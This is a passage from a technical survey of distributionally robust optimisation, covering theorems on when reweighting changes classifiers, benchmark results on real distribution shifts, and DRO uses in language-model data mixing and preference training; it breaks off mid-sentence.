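People usually judge a classifier by its error rate, which is the average of the 0-1 loss (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one). Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that under this loss, ranking classifiers by their worst-case risk over an f-divergence ball gives the same order as ranking them by their ordinary error rates.

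The proof assumes that the loss takes only two values and that the adversary may reweight every record as it likes. All misclassified records then have the same loss, so the adversary has no reason to prefer one to another. Because $f$ is convex, spreading the extra weight evenly over them uses the least of its budget. The worst-case risk therefore depends only on how many records the classifier gets wrong, and it rises with that number. If another classifier makes more errors, the adversary can give them the same total weight with a smaller change and use the rest of its budget to add more weight.

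For CVaR at level $a$ and an error rate of $p$, the worst-case error is

$$\min\{1, \; p/a\}$$

as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, show. For a chi-squared ball, the earlier small-radius formula applies, with $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ as the standard deviation of the losses.

| Error rate | CVaR at 20 per cent | Chi-squared, radius $1/8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 50 per cent | 25 per cent |
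| 12 per cent | 60 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 100 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 100 per cent | 53 per cent |

Classifiers whose worst-case error reaches 100 per cent are tied, but no classifier has a lower worst-case error than the one with the fewest errors. This is still true when the model class is restricted, because the ranking holds for any two classifiers.

Suppose one classifier mislabels both members of group B in the ten records, and another mislabels three members of group A. CVaR at 50 per cent is 40 per cent for the first and 60 per cent for the second, so minimising CVaR selects the first, even though it is wrong on all of group B. The worst-group error is 100 per cent for the first and 37.5 per cent for the second, so group DRO selects the second.

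The theorem also implies that choosing a model's settings by the lowest worst-case error over such a ball on validation data is in effect choosing them by the highest average accuracy. In the earlier experiments, choosing settings by average accuracy lost much of the benefit of robust training.

### Training on a smooth loss

The 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use it. In practice, people train with a smooth substitute, such as the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is positive if the predicted label is right and grows with the model's confidence in the correct label. Since this loss takes many values, DRO can change the trained model.

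Hu and colleagues show that the change amounts to using a different loss. At the DRO solution, the adversary's weights never decrease as the loss grows, and records with equal losses can have equal weights. So each weight is $h(\ell_i)/n$ for some non-decreasing function $h$, and the weighted gradient is zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(\ell_i)\,\nabla \ell_i = 0$$

If $H$ is a function with slope $h$, then by the chain rule the gradient of $H(\ell_i)$ is $h(\ell_i)\nabla \ell_i$, so ERM with the loss $H(\ell)$ satisfies the same equation. Hu and colleagues call this loss "steeper" than the original. If the original loss is convex and the model is linear, both problems are convex and the DRO solution is a global minimum of each. For other models, such as neural networks, the theorem shows only that the DRO solution is a stationary point of both, meaning that the gradient is zero there.

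Under KL with $\lambda = 1$, for instance, $h$ is proportional to $e^{\ell}$, and the logistic loss becomes $1 + e^{-m}$. Apart from the constant, this is the exponential loss, which some boosting methods use. If the model confidently gets a record wrong, with a margin of $-5$, the steeper loss multiplies that record's influence by about 149 relative to records it confidently gets right. If the record's label is a typing error, the error distorts training far more than it would under ERM.

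The steeper loss may barely change the predicted labels. Suppose the task is to predict which group each of the ten cases belongs to, without any inputs. ERM gives group B a probability of 20 per cent. If the adversary can raise group B's share to 40 per cent, DRO gives it a probability of 40 per cent. Both models still predict A every time. A larger radius can raise the probability to 50 per cent but no further, because above that members of group A would have the higher loss and the adversary would shift weight to them.

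Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an unrestricted model class and a known training distribution. Suppose a DRO classifier predicted the less common label at some input. Cases with the more common label would have the higher loss, so the adversary would give them at least as much extra weight. They would still be the majority after reweighting, so the classifier's best response would be to predict their label. DRO therefore predicts the more common label at every input to which the adversary gives any weight, just as ERM does.

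With a restricted model class, a steeper loss can move the boundary between predicted labels. However, by the 0-1 theorem, the resulting classifier cannot have a lower worst-case error than the classifier with the fewest errors. It may still do better on a particular group, because worst-group accuracy is a different measure from worst-case error.

In regression, the loss we train on is usually the loss we care about, and the number that training changes is the prediction. CVaR did lower the worst-case loss when it moved the prediction for the ten outcomes from 0.8 to 2, but it is still sensitive to outliers.

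### Eight classification tasks

Hu and colleagues compared ERM, DRO over a KL ball of radius 0.5, and a version of DRO whose adversary could reweight only whole groups, within the same radius. They trained linear classifiers on eight data sets, randomly splitting each into training and test data 50 times. In the results below, each class is a group. Group-adversarial error is the error rate after the adversary reweights the classes in the test data. All figures are percentages.

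| Data set | Ordinary error: ERM | DRO | Grouped DRO | Group-adversarial error: ERM | DRO | Grouped DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Satimage (land cover) | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| Letter (printed letters) | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| Blood (blood donors) | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |

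On Adult, plain DRO had almost the same error rates as ERM. Grouped DRO cut the group-adversarial error by more than a third but raised the ordinary error by 3.4 points. On Satimage, plain DRO was worse than ERM on both measures, possibly because of its sensitivity to outliers, and grouping by class did not help.

Hu and colleagues also merged the classes of four data sets into broader ones and used the original classes as groups. On Satimage with these groups, grouped DRO had a group-adversarial error of 50.5 per cent, compared with 62.1 for ERM. Grouped DRO had a lower group-adversarial error than ERM in eleven of the twelve comparisons, while plain DRO did in only two (Letter and Blood with classes as groups). But the test favoured grouped DRO, which was trained with the same groups and radius.

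The logistic losses on Adult help explain why the error rates barely moved. Plain DRO lowered the worst-case loss from 1.28 to 0.69, as intended, but a model that gives both labels a probability of one half also has a loss of 0.69. DRO's ordinary loss was 0.65, nearly twice ERM's 0.33, while its error rate was only 0.1 points higher, so the robust model was mostly predicting the same labels with less confidence.

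### Changing the premises of the 0-1 argument

Grouping works because the adversary can no longer pick out individual errors. Two classifiers with the same error rate can then have different worst-case errors, depending on how their errors are distributed across the groups. Hu and colleagues suggest grouping records by class, by subclass, or by the time and place of collection.

A Wasserstein adversary can move a correctly classified point across the boundary, so each point's distance from the boundary matters as well as its label. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a 2023 result by Ho-Nguyen and Wright that, for linear classifiers, Wasserstein DRO is equivalent to minimising a ramp loss with a penalty on the coefficients. The ramp loss slopes near the boundary and is constant far from it, so a distant outlier counts no more than a nearby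 error. The equivalence between worst-case and ordinary error is therefore specific to adversaries that only reweight the data.

*Boosted CVaR Classification* avoids this problem by choosing a classifier at random for each prediction. Suppose five classifiers each have an error rate of 10 per cent and no record is misclassified by more than one of them. Half the records then have a 20 per cent chance of an error, and the others have none. The adversary must choose its weights before the random draw, so CVaR at 10 per cent is 20 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for any one of the classifiers alone. The average error is the same, but randomising spreads it over more records. Zhai and colleagues train the classifiers one after another on reweighted data, and report better tail performance than single classifiers on four data sets.

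The predicted probabilities themselves can also matter. If the clinic gives extra care to anyone with at least a 30 per cent chance of belonging to group B, raising someone's predicted probability from 20 to 40 per cent changes its decision. The 0-1 theorem does not apply here, because the clinic no longer treats both kinds of error as equally serious.

### When the model fits every training record

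An overparameterised model has more parameters than training records and can often fit every record exactly. Every weighted average of its training losses is then zero, so the model minimises both the ERM and DRO objectives. Many models may fit the training data perfectly but make different predictions for new cases, so whether reweighting matters depends on which of them the training algorithm finds.

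If we add a second input that exactly copies the first to the earlier example of a line through two groups, members of group A have inputs $(0, 0)$ and outcome 0, and members of group B have inputs $(1, 1)$ and outcome 4. Any two coefficients that add up to 4 fit all ten records, but different pairs give different predictions for a new patient with inputs $(1, 0)$. Under squared loss, gradient descent starting from zero always moves both coefficients by the same amount, so both end at 2. With a step size of 0.1, each step closes 8 per cent of the remaining gap if group B has a fifth of the weight, and 20 per cent if it has half. Reweighting towards group B therefore speeds up training but does not change the final coefficients.

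Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove this for linear models in general. Their "generalized reweighting" includes fixed weights, such as those of importance weighting, and weights that change at every step, as in most kinds of DRO. Under squared loss, with a factor of $\tfrac12$ to simplify the gradient, each step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)} \left(\theta^{(t)\top} x_i - y_i\right) x_i$$

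Whatever the weights, each step changes $\theta$ by a linear combination of the training inputs $x_i$, so the total change since the start is also a linear combination of them.

Suppose two training runs start from the same parameters, weight the records differently and both fit every record. Let $v$ be the difference between their final parameters. Both models make the same prediction for each training record, so $v^\top x_i = 0$ for every $i$. But $v$ is a linear combination of the $x_i$, so $v^\top v = 0$, which means $v$ is zero and the two runs end at the same model.

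The argument assumes that the methods use gradient descent from the same starting point and that the training loss falls to zero. A linear model can fit the training data exactly if no input is a linear combination of the others. Zhai and colleagues prove that training then reaches an exact fit, provided the steps are small and every record's weight converges to a positive value. They illustrate the result by training a linear model with 784 coefficients on six images of handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same coefficients.

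### From linear models to wide networks

When a very wide neural network trains under suitable conditions, each parameter moves only slightly from its starting value. The network's output then changes almost linearly with its parameters:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + (\theta - \theta_0)^\top \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)$$

This is a linear model with $\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)$ in place of the inputs, so the earlier argument applies. Zhai and colleagues prove that the approximation stays accurate throughout training, even as the weights change. For squared loss and layers of width $D$, the final predictions of the reweighted network and the ERM network differ by at most order $D^{-1/4}$ at any input of bounded size. Making the network 10,000 times as wide makes this bound ten times smaller.

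The theorem covers only fully connected networks with smooth activation functions, trained from a particular random initialisation with small steps and for unlimited time. It also requires the gradients at the training records to be linearly independent and each record's weight to settle at a positive value. CVaR does not meet the last condition because it gives most records no weight. The linear argument still applies to CVaR if the trained model fits every record.

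Zhai and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary networks may not behave like these wide ones. Many practical networks do learn new features of their inputs, which a network whose parameters hardly move cannot do. The theorem may therefore explain why reweighting has little effect in practice, but it does not prove that this is the reason in any given network.

Classification differs because the logistic loss never quite reaches zero. Once a linear model classifies every training record correctly, its coefficients keep growing, and only their direction settles. Zhai and colleagues prove that the direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training points. The weights do not affect it. For a large margin, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight of $w$ changes it to

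$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}$$

Quadrupling a record's weight is therefore like reducing its margin by $\log 4 \approx 1.4$. That matters when margins are around 2, but hardly at all when they have grown to 1,000.

This proof does not extend directly to wide networks, because their parameters also grow without limit and the linear approximation fails. Zhai and colleagues instead add a penalty that keeps the parameters finite. If the training loss still falls below $\varepsilon$, the network predicts the same labels as the max-margin model wherever that model is confident enough. The required confidence falls by only about a third when $\varepsilon$ drops from 0.01 to 0.0001.

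### When the weights matter again

If a model cannot fit every record, the weights on the records determine which errors it makes. This applies to every example in which the model predicts one number for everyone, and to many small linear models. The argument about overparameterised models does not apply to them, but the argument about 0-1 loss still does if they are classifiers and the adversary can reweight individual records.

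The group weights also affect the result when training stops early. In the example with two copied inputs, the correct sum of the coefficients is 4. After ten steps, the fitted sum is 2.3 if group B has a fifth of the weight and 3.6 if it has half. A large penalty on the squared coefficients can have a similar effect. With a penalty strength of 0.4, the sums are 2 and 2.9, but with a strength of 0.004, both are within 0.04 of the correct value.

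Zhai and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for wide networks under squared loss. If a penalised network's training loss still falls below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, apart from the error due to limited width. Reweighting can therefore matter only if the penalty noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that group DRO needed strong regularisation or early stopping.

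Another option is a loss with a heavier tail. If the loss is $1/m$ for large margins, quadrupling a record's weight is like dividing its margin by four, so the weight still matters however large the margins become. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) tested such losses on image data with imbalanced classes. Importance weighting did significantly better with them than with cross-entropy, and exaggerating the weights improved the results further. Early stopping helped with both losses, but the heavy-tailed loss still did better.

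Training can also require larger margins on small groups instead of reweighting their losses. Zhai and colleagues point out that dividing the model's scores by class-specific constants changes the final classifier, whereas adding constants to the scores affects only the path of training.

Removing records differs from giving them a small positive weight because the model no longer has to fit them. This may explain why, in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, subsampling depended less on strong regularisation than group DRO or group weights did. More training data and a better starting point, such as a pretrained network, can also change the final model.

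The 0-1 theorem does not apply to DRO with group structure, but group structure alone is not enough to avoid the argument about overparameterised models. A linear model that fits every record reaches the same solution under group weights as under any others.

| Case | 0-1 argument | Overparameterised argument |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier, adversary reweights records | Applies | Does not apply |
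| Small classifier, adversary reweights groups | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Small regression model | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Large linear regression model that fits every record | Does not apply | Applies |
| Large linear classifier that fits every record, group weights | Does not apply | Applies |

### DRO as ordinary training on rebalanced data

Even when DRO changes the model, ordinary training on a different mix of data might have given the same result. Sagawa and colleagues showed this for group DRO with convex losses. Without assuming convexity, Słowik and Bottou (2022) prove a weaker result in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, that every local minimum of a DRO problem with finitely many distributions is a stationary point of the expected loss on some mixture of them.

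If the loss on every mixture of the distributions had a nonzero gradient at some point, a small step from that point could lower the loss on every distribution at once. The step would also lower the largest of these losses, so the point could not be a local minimum of the worst-case loss. Słowik and Bottou extend the result to infinite sets of distributions under further conditions, which hold, for example, when the data lie in a bounded region and the gradients vary smoothly.

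A stationary point need not be a minimum. In one of Słowik and Bottou's examples, two losses cross at a point where both curves bend downwards. That point minimises the larger of the two losses, but it is a local maximum of the equal mixture, so ordinary training on the mixture would move away from it. They suspect that this is rare in large networks. They also note that the usual DRO algorithms, which alternate between updating the mixture weights and the model, fail in such cases too. They see little practical difference between these algorithms and ordinary training on a well-chosen mixture.

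The converse requires an allowance $r_g$ for each group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(\theta, z)] - r_g \right\}$$

Any local minimum of the loss on a mixture is also a local solution to this problem if each group's allowance is set to its loss at that minimum. In the running example, the ERM prediction of 0.8 is a solution when the allowances are 0.64 for group A and 10.24 for group B. With equal allowances, the solution is the group DRO prediction of 2. Ordinary training is therefore a form of DRO with a much larger allowance for group B.

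Choosing the allowances means deciding which differences between groups are acceptable, and neither a DRO algorithm nor a supposedly unbiased data set can settle that. Słowik and Bottou recommend first training a separate model for each group. If even these models perform unacceptably, DRO cannot help, and better data or a better model is needed. Otherwise, their losses can serve as the allowances, which turns the objective into minimax regret.

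The choice of mixture also affects what counts as an improvement. In *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021), a linear classifier trained by ERM was right for 97 per cent of a majority group and 58 per cent of a minority, while one trained by DRO was right for 83 and 82 per cent. The paper reports that average accuracy rose from 77.5 to 82.5 per cent, but these averages weight both groups equally. If the majority made up 80 per cent of the population, overall accuracy would fall from 89.2 to 82.8 per cent.

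## Tests on real shifts and in language models

A real deployment site has its own mixture of cases, so a test there does not depend on how researchers weight the groups. The site may also differ from the training data in ways that no reweighting can reproduce. Li, Mao and colleagues observe that most DRO theory does not cover performance in a particular target environment. A method can therefore meet all its theoretical guarantees and still perform worse than ERM in these tests.

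### Images from new places

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM, group DRO and a dozen other methods on DomainBed, a collection of seven image data sets. Each data set has several domains, such as photographs, sketches and cartoons of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all but one domain and tested on the remaining one.

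With settings chosen on held-out data from the training domains, accuracy averaged 66.6 per cent for ERM and 64.8 per cent for group DRO. More than half of that gap came from one large data set, where ERM reached 40.9 per cent and group DRO 33.3 per cent. With settings chosen on data from the test domain, the averages rose to 68.7 per cent for ERM and 67.9 per cent for group DRO.

Group DRO had no guarantee here, because the left-out domain is not a mixture of the others, just as sketches are not a mixture of photographs and cartoons. Later gains came from other methods. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averaged a network's parameters over many steps of ordinary training. On five of the data sets, this raised ERM's average accuracy from 64.2 to 66.9 per cent, compared with 60.7 per cent for group DRO in the original results.

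The table shows four comparisons that Koh and colleagues made on WILDS, each using the measure they chose for that task. The F1 score accounts for both missed and false detections, and higher is better.

| Task | Measure | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images from a new hospital | Accuracy | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Animals in photographs from new camera sites | F1 score, averaged over species | 31.0 | 23.9 |
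| Land use in later satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| Toxic online comments | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0 | 70.0 |

The comments task is the only one of these where every test group also appears in training and where group DRO performed best. For this task, Koh and colleagues selected models by worst-group accuracy on validation data containing the same groups. For the hospitals, camera sites and satellite images, they used validation data from a further set of hospitals, sites or years.

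In the talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong argues that larger training sets have made image classifiers robust, but changes to the training algorithm have not. More data can work for images because the right label for a picture rarely depends on where it was taken, so one model can, in principle, be right everywhere.

### Census records and taxi rides

A census record leaves out much of what determines a person's income. If these missing factors differ between two places, the relation between the recorded inputs and income also differs, and no single model of those inputs can be best in both places.

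Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured how often this happens. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses five data sets of census and traffic records. They ran 22 methods with 200 configurations each on every pair of training and deployment sites, more than 86,000 configurations in all. To explain each drop in accuracy, they used the decomposition by Cai and colleagues, which compares losses on a population common to both sites. They applied it to their best XGBoost model, a standard type that adds together many small decision trees.

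The table shows the seven pairs they examined most closely. The last column, $R^2$, measures how well a straight line predicts a configuration's accuracy in deployment from its accuracy at the training site. It is 1 when the line fits perfectly and 0 when there is no linear relation.

| Prediction | Training site, then deployment site | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from conditional shift | $R^2$ |
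|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least \$50,000 | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride of at least 30 minutes | New York City, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe road accident | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York in 2010, New York in 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
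| Income of at least \$50,000 | Mostly under 25, mostly older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last pair because they found few natural cases in which a shift in the inputs accounted for most of the drop in performance. They drew 80 per cent of the training data from young Californians and reversed the proportions for the test data.

Among 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, conditional shift accounted for over half the drop in 87 per cent. The introduction to the same paper says that conditional shift was the main cause in 80 per cent. Both figures describe large drops in economic and traffic data, so they don't show how common conditional shift is in general. They also depend on which variables the records contain.

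Many earlier tests avoided the problem. Liu and colleagues took popular data sets, including COMPAS, trained a model $f_P$ on the largest demographic group $P$ and tested it on the smallest group $Q$. They then computed its relative regret,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f_P)]}{\min_f \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f)]} - 1$$

which is the extra error compared with the best model for the smallest group. It was small in every case, so a model for one group was nearly right for the other. Success on such data says little about Puerto Rico.

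If a model's accuracy on the source data predicted its accuracy on the target data, one could pick the model with the best source accuracy. In WhyShift, source accuracy predicted target accuracy well only for the last two pairs, where a shift in the inputs caused most of the drop. The size of the conditional share does not fully explain this pattern, since the taxi pair has the largest share but also the highest $R^2$ of the first five.

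*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt, 2023) found a more regular pattern across 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, with accuracy under shift rising roughly in line with ordinary accuracy. Robust methods could narrow the gap between the two, but they lowered ordinary accuracy. The two benchmarks use different tasks and their results differ, so it seems worth checking that the relation holds for a given shift before relying on it.

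### A missing column

Liu and colleagues looked for the cause of the drop between California and Puerto Rico. They trained one model on each place, weighted both towards the kinds of people found in both places, and fitted a small decision tree to the differences between the models' predictions. The largest differences were among college-educated people in jobs such as management, business and education.

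These jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. The data set had no column for language, so Liu and colleagues added each person's English proficiency from the census. Accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.4 to 79.7 per cent, while accuracy in California stayed at about 82, so the gap between the two shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.

DRO could not have produced this solution. Without the column, a Californian who speaks fluent English and a Puerto Rican who doesn't may have identical records, in which case a model must give them the same prediction. Reweighting can only move that prediction towards one person's outcome or the other's.

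The same column made no significant difference when the deployment site was South Dakota. Namkoong identifies education as the missing variable for the move from West Virginia to Maryland. Choosing what to add therefore requires some knowledge of the new site.

Labelled records from the target site also help. Liu and colleagues added 250 records from Puerto Rico to 20,000 from California. Taking all 250 from the group that differed most between the two places improved accuracy more than drawing them at random, but they needed data from Puerto Rico to identify that group.

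### Robust networks against ordinary trees

The 22 methods in WhyShift included CVaR, chi-squared DRO, the DORO versions of both, and group DRO. Liu and colleagues implemented all five with neural networks and compared them with ordinary networks, linear models, and tree ensembles such as XGBoost.

Tree ensembles did well in deployment on six of the seven pairs. Their accuracy fell about as much as that of other methods, so they probably did well because they fitted the training site better. DRO was competitive on three pairs (Mississippi to Hawaii, New York to Bogotá, and younger to older people) and did worse on the others. Its results also varied greatly with its settings.

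This comparison changes both the objective and the model, since the DRO methods used neural networks and the strongest ordinary methods used trees. A robust network may therefore lose to an ordinary tree ensemble because of its model, even if its objective is good. Liu and colleagues ran methods that balance classes or groups on XGBoost, which allows a cleaner comparison. These methods did not clearly improve on XGBoost alone.

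The main results use settings chosen on validation data from the training site. Liu and colleagues tried three criteria for choosing them: highest average accuracy, smallest gap between subgroups and highest worst-subgroup accuracy. The criterion made little difference for the move to Puerto Rico, but choosing settings on validation data from Puerto Rico substantially improved both DRO and the tree ensembles. The candidates may therefore include a robust model that suits the new site, with no way to identify it from the old site's data.

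The 2025 revision by Liu, Wang and colleagues extends the benchmark to eight data sets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Robust methods again did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and how settings were chosen mattered more than the ambiguity set or its radius. Li, Mao and colleagues cite the revision as a 2026 paper with Wang as first author.

Some researchers still recommend DRO when data from the new site are unavailable. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of customer churn whose accuracy fell after both the inputs and their relation to the outcome changed. The researchers could still see new data, so they redesigned the model and kept updating it. A firm entering a new market often has no such data. It then has good reason to want a method like DRO, but it can't do the kind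 of tuning that helped DRO most in WhyShift.

Separating the effect of the ambiguity set from that of the model requires testing the same sets on several types of model. *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library for this, called dro, which offers 14 kinds of DRO and nine types of model, in 79 combinations. The library solves linear and kernel models exactly. For trees and neural networks, it gives approximate solutions and supports fewer kinds of ambiguity set.

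The library also makes some slow methods practical. With 10,000 records, it cut the time for marginal DRO from over two hours to under three seconds, and for outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO from nearly three hours to about two and a half minutes. It can also generate a model's worst-case distribution, which the user can compare with real data.

### Does the worst case look like a real place?

Namkoong reports an analysis of 10,000 DRO models trained on census data. Model type had the largest effect, and trees performed much better than the other types. The effect of the ambiguity set was inconsistent and differed between predicting income and predicting insurance. DRO did not reliably improve accuracy even on the worst state, although it is meant to protect against roughly this kind of worst case.

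Namkoong then examined the worst-case distribution of a DRO model trained on Californian data and concluded that it did not match the real states. In a further test, ordinary tree ensembles were trained on the worst-case distribution from KL-based DRO. For predictions of insurance coverage, this raised accuracy in the worst-performing of 50 states but greatly lowered overall accuracy.

The mismatch may arise because an adversary that reweights whole records gives more weight to unlikely outcomes, which here means unlikely incomes in every occupation. The real difference between California and Puerto Rico mostly affected certain jobs and had a cause other than chance.

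Namkoong therefore proposes building ambiguity sets from observed shifts. In one experiment, the adversary could change only the inputs that differed most between age groups. In another, which tested a shift from Nebraska to Louisiana, it could change only the outcome and selected inputs, such as income. Performance varied a lot with the choice of variables, so a smaller ambiguity set helps only if it lets the right variables change. Kalagarla takes a related approach in *Mixed-Feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, using a Wasserstein set in which some features are more likely to shift than others.

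Some shifts also change the columns themselves. *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tests models on such feature shifts, for example when a column is no longer available. The ambiguity sets discussed so far assume the same columns in training and deployment.

### Choosing the text for a language model

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas list uses of DRO in pretraining, fine-tuning, pruning and aligning language models. The best-known use in pretraining is DoReMi, which sets how much text to take from each source. Xie, Pham and colleagues introduced it in 2023 in *DoReMi: Optimizing Data Mixtures Speeds Up Language Model Pretraining*.

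A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is high when it gives the actual token a low probability. Some sources always have a higher loss than others because their text is less predictable, and plain group DRO would concentrate its weight on them.

DoReMi avoids this by measuring excess loss:

1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture of sources.
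2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO. For each source $g$, compute the average excess $\lambda_g$ of the proxy's loss over the reference model's loss, counting negative values as zero.
3. Multiply each source's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\lambda_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, rescale the weights to add up to 1, and mix in a small equal share for every source.
4. Average the weights over the whole run, and train a large model in the ordinary way on text in these proportions.

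Suppose web pages and computer code start with equal weights. The proxy's losses are 3.0 on web pages and 1.5 on code, and the reference model's are 2.8 and 1.4, so the excess losses are 0.2 and 0.1. With $\eta = 1$, the web's share rises to 52.5 per cent before the equal share is mixed in. If the update used the proxy's losses instead of the excess losses, the web's share would rise to 82 per cent.

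In Słowik and Bottou's terms, the reference model's losses are the allowances. They are not the lowest possible losses, so the excess over them is not the regret that minimax regret optimisation uses. With a poor reference model, the excess on a source can be small even when there is still much to learn from it.

Xie and colleagues used DoReMi with two 280-million-parameter models to choose the proportions of the Pile's 22 sources for training an 8-billion-parameter model. DoReMi raised the share of general web text from 11 to 61 per cent. The large model's accuracy on downstream tasks was on average 6.5 percentage points higher than with the Pile's default proportions, and it reached the default model's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Training the two small models took 8 per cent of the compute used to train the large one.

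DoReMi chose the proportions without using the later tasks. On a second collection, its proportions performed as well as ones that other researchers had tuned on such tasks. This is a stronger comparison than the one with the Pile's defaults, which the Pile's creators had set by judgement.

The large model's loss fell on all 22 sources, including those whose share DoReMi had reduced. A method that only trades one group's loss against another's would not be expected to do this. General web text probably teaches the model things that also help on other sources. The final model is trained by ERM, so any benefit from DRO comes through the proportions of the sources in the training data.

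Later comparisons were less favourable:

- Albalak, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Data Mixing for Language Model Pre-Training*, adjusted the proportions while training the main model. On the Pile, they reached the final loss of the next best method in 19 per cent fewer steps, in a comparison that included DoReMi.
- Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures and used regression to predict which mixture would work best. They matched or exceeded DoReMi with about a tenth of the compute for choosing proportions. They aimed for a low loss on web text, which they had found to go with good results on later tasks.
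- Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, compared several mixing methods, including DoReMi, with equal sampling from every source. None of the existing methods consistently had a lower average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, and some results were worse by as much as 6.9 points.

The last comparison measured average performance, whereas DoReMi's small model minimises the worst excess loss. But Xie and colleagues also judged their method mainly by averages. The results leave little doubt that data proportions matter, but they are much weaker evidence that a worst-case objective is the best way to find them.

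### Three places for the ambiguity set in preference training

After pretraining, developers often train a language model on human preferences. Annotators see a prompt $x$ and two answers, and mark the better one, $y_w$, and the worse one, $y_l$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then learns to write answers with high rewards.

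Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Its loss on one pair is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. The loss is low when training has raised the probability of the better answer relative to that of the worse one.

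*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) puts the ambiguity set around the distribution of preference pairs. The KL version gives exponentially more weight to pairs with a high loss, and the Wasserstein version penalises how quickly the loss changes as the data change. Both allow the preferences themselves to shift. In tests, simulated annotators scored answers by a mixture of two criteria. The robust models lost less performance than DPO models as the mixture moved away from the one used in training.

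In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic (2025) developed robust versions of RLHF and DPO to guard against a change in the prompts. They trained them on one large collection of preferences and tested them on two others. The robust reward models were more accurate on average, most clearly on some tasks, such as reasoning. But the annotators may also have differed between collections, so these gains do not show that only the prompts changed.

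*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies group DRO to groups of annotators. On survey data about opinions in different countries, the method improved results for the worst-off group and reduced the differences in loss between groups. It requires a group label for each preference.

The first two methods need a radius instead. As with the census records, someone without data from the new users can't tell which radius works best for those users.

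### Flipped labels or different tastes

An annotator may also click the wrong answer. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, address such errors with a method called Dr. DPO, short for distributionally robustifying DPO. Its loss is

$$-\beta' \log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}\right)$$

Despite its name, Dr. DPO is the optimistic version of exponential tilting, because the exponent has a minus sign. It gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, whereas the KL version by Xu and colleagues gives them more. In experiments, Dr. DPO did better than DPO both with randomly flipped labels and without added flips.

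Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use an estimate $\varepsilon$ of the share of flipped labels. If $\ell$ is the loss for the recorded choice and $\ell'$ is the loss for the opposite one, their corrected loss is

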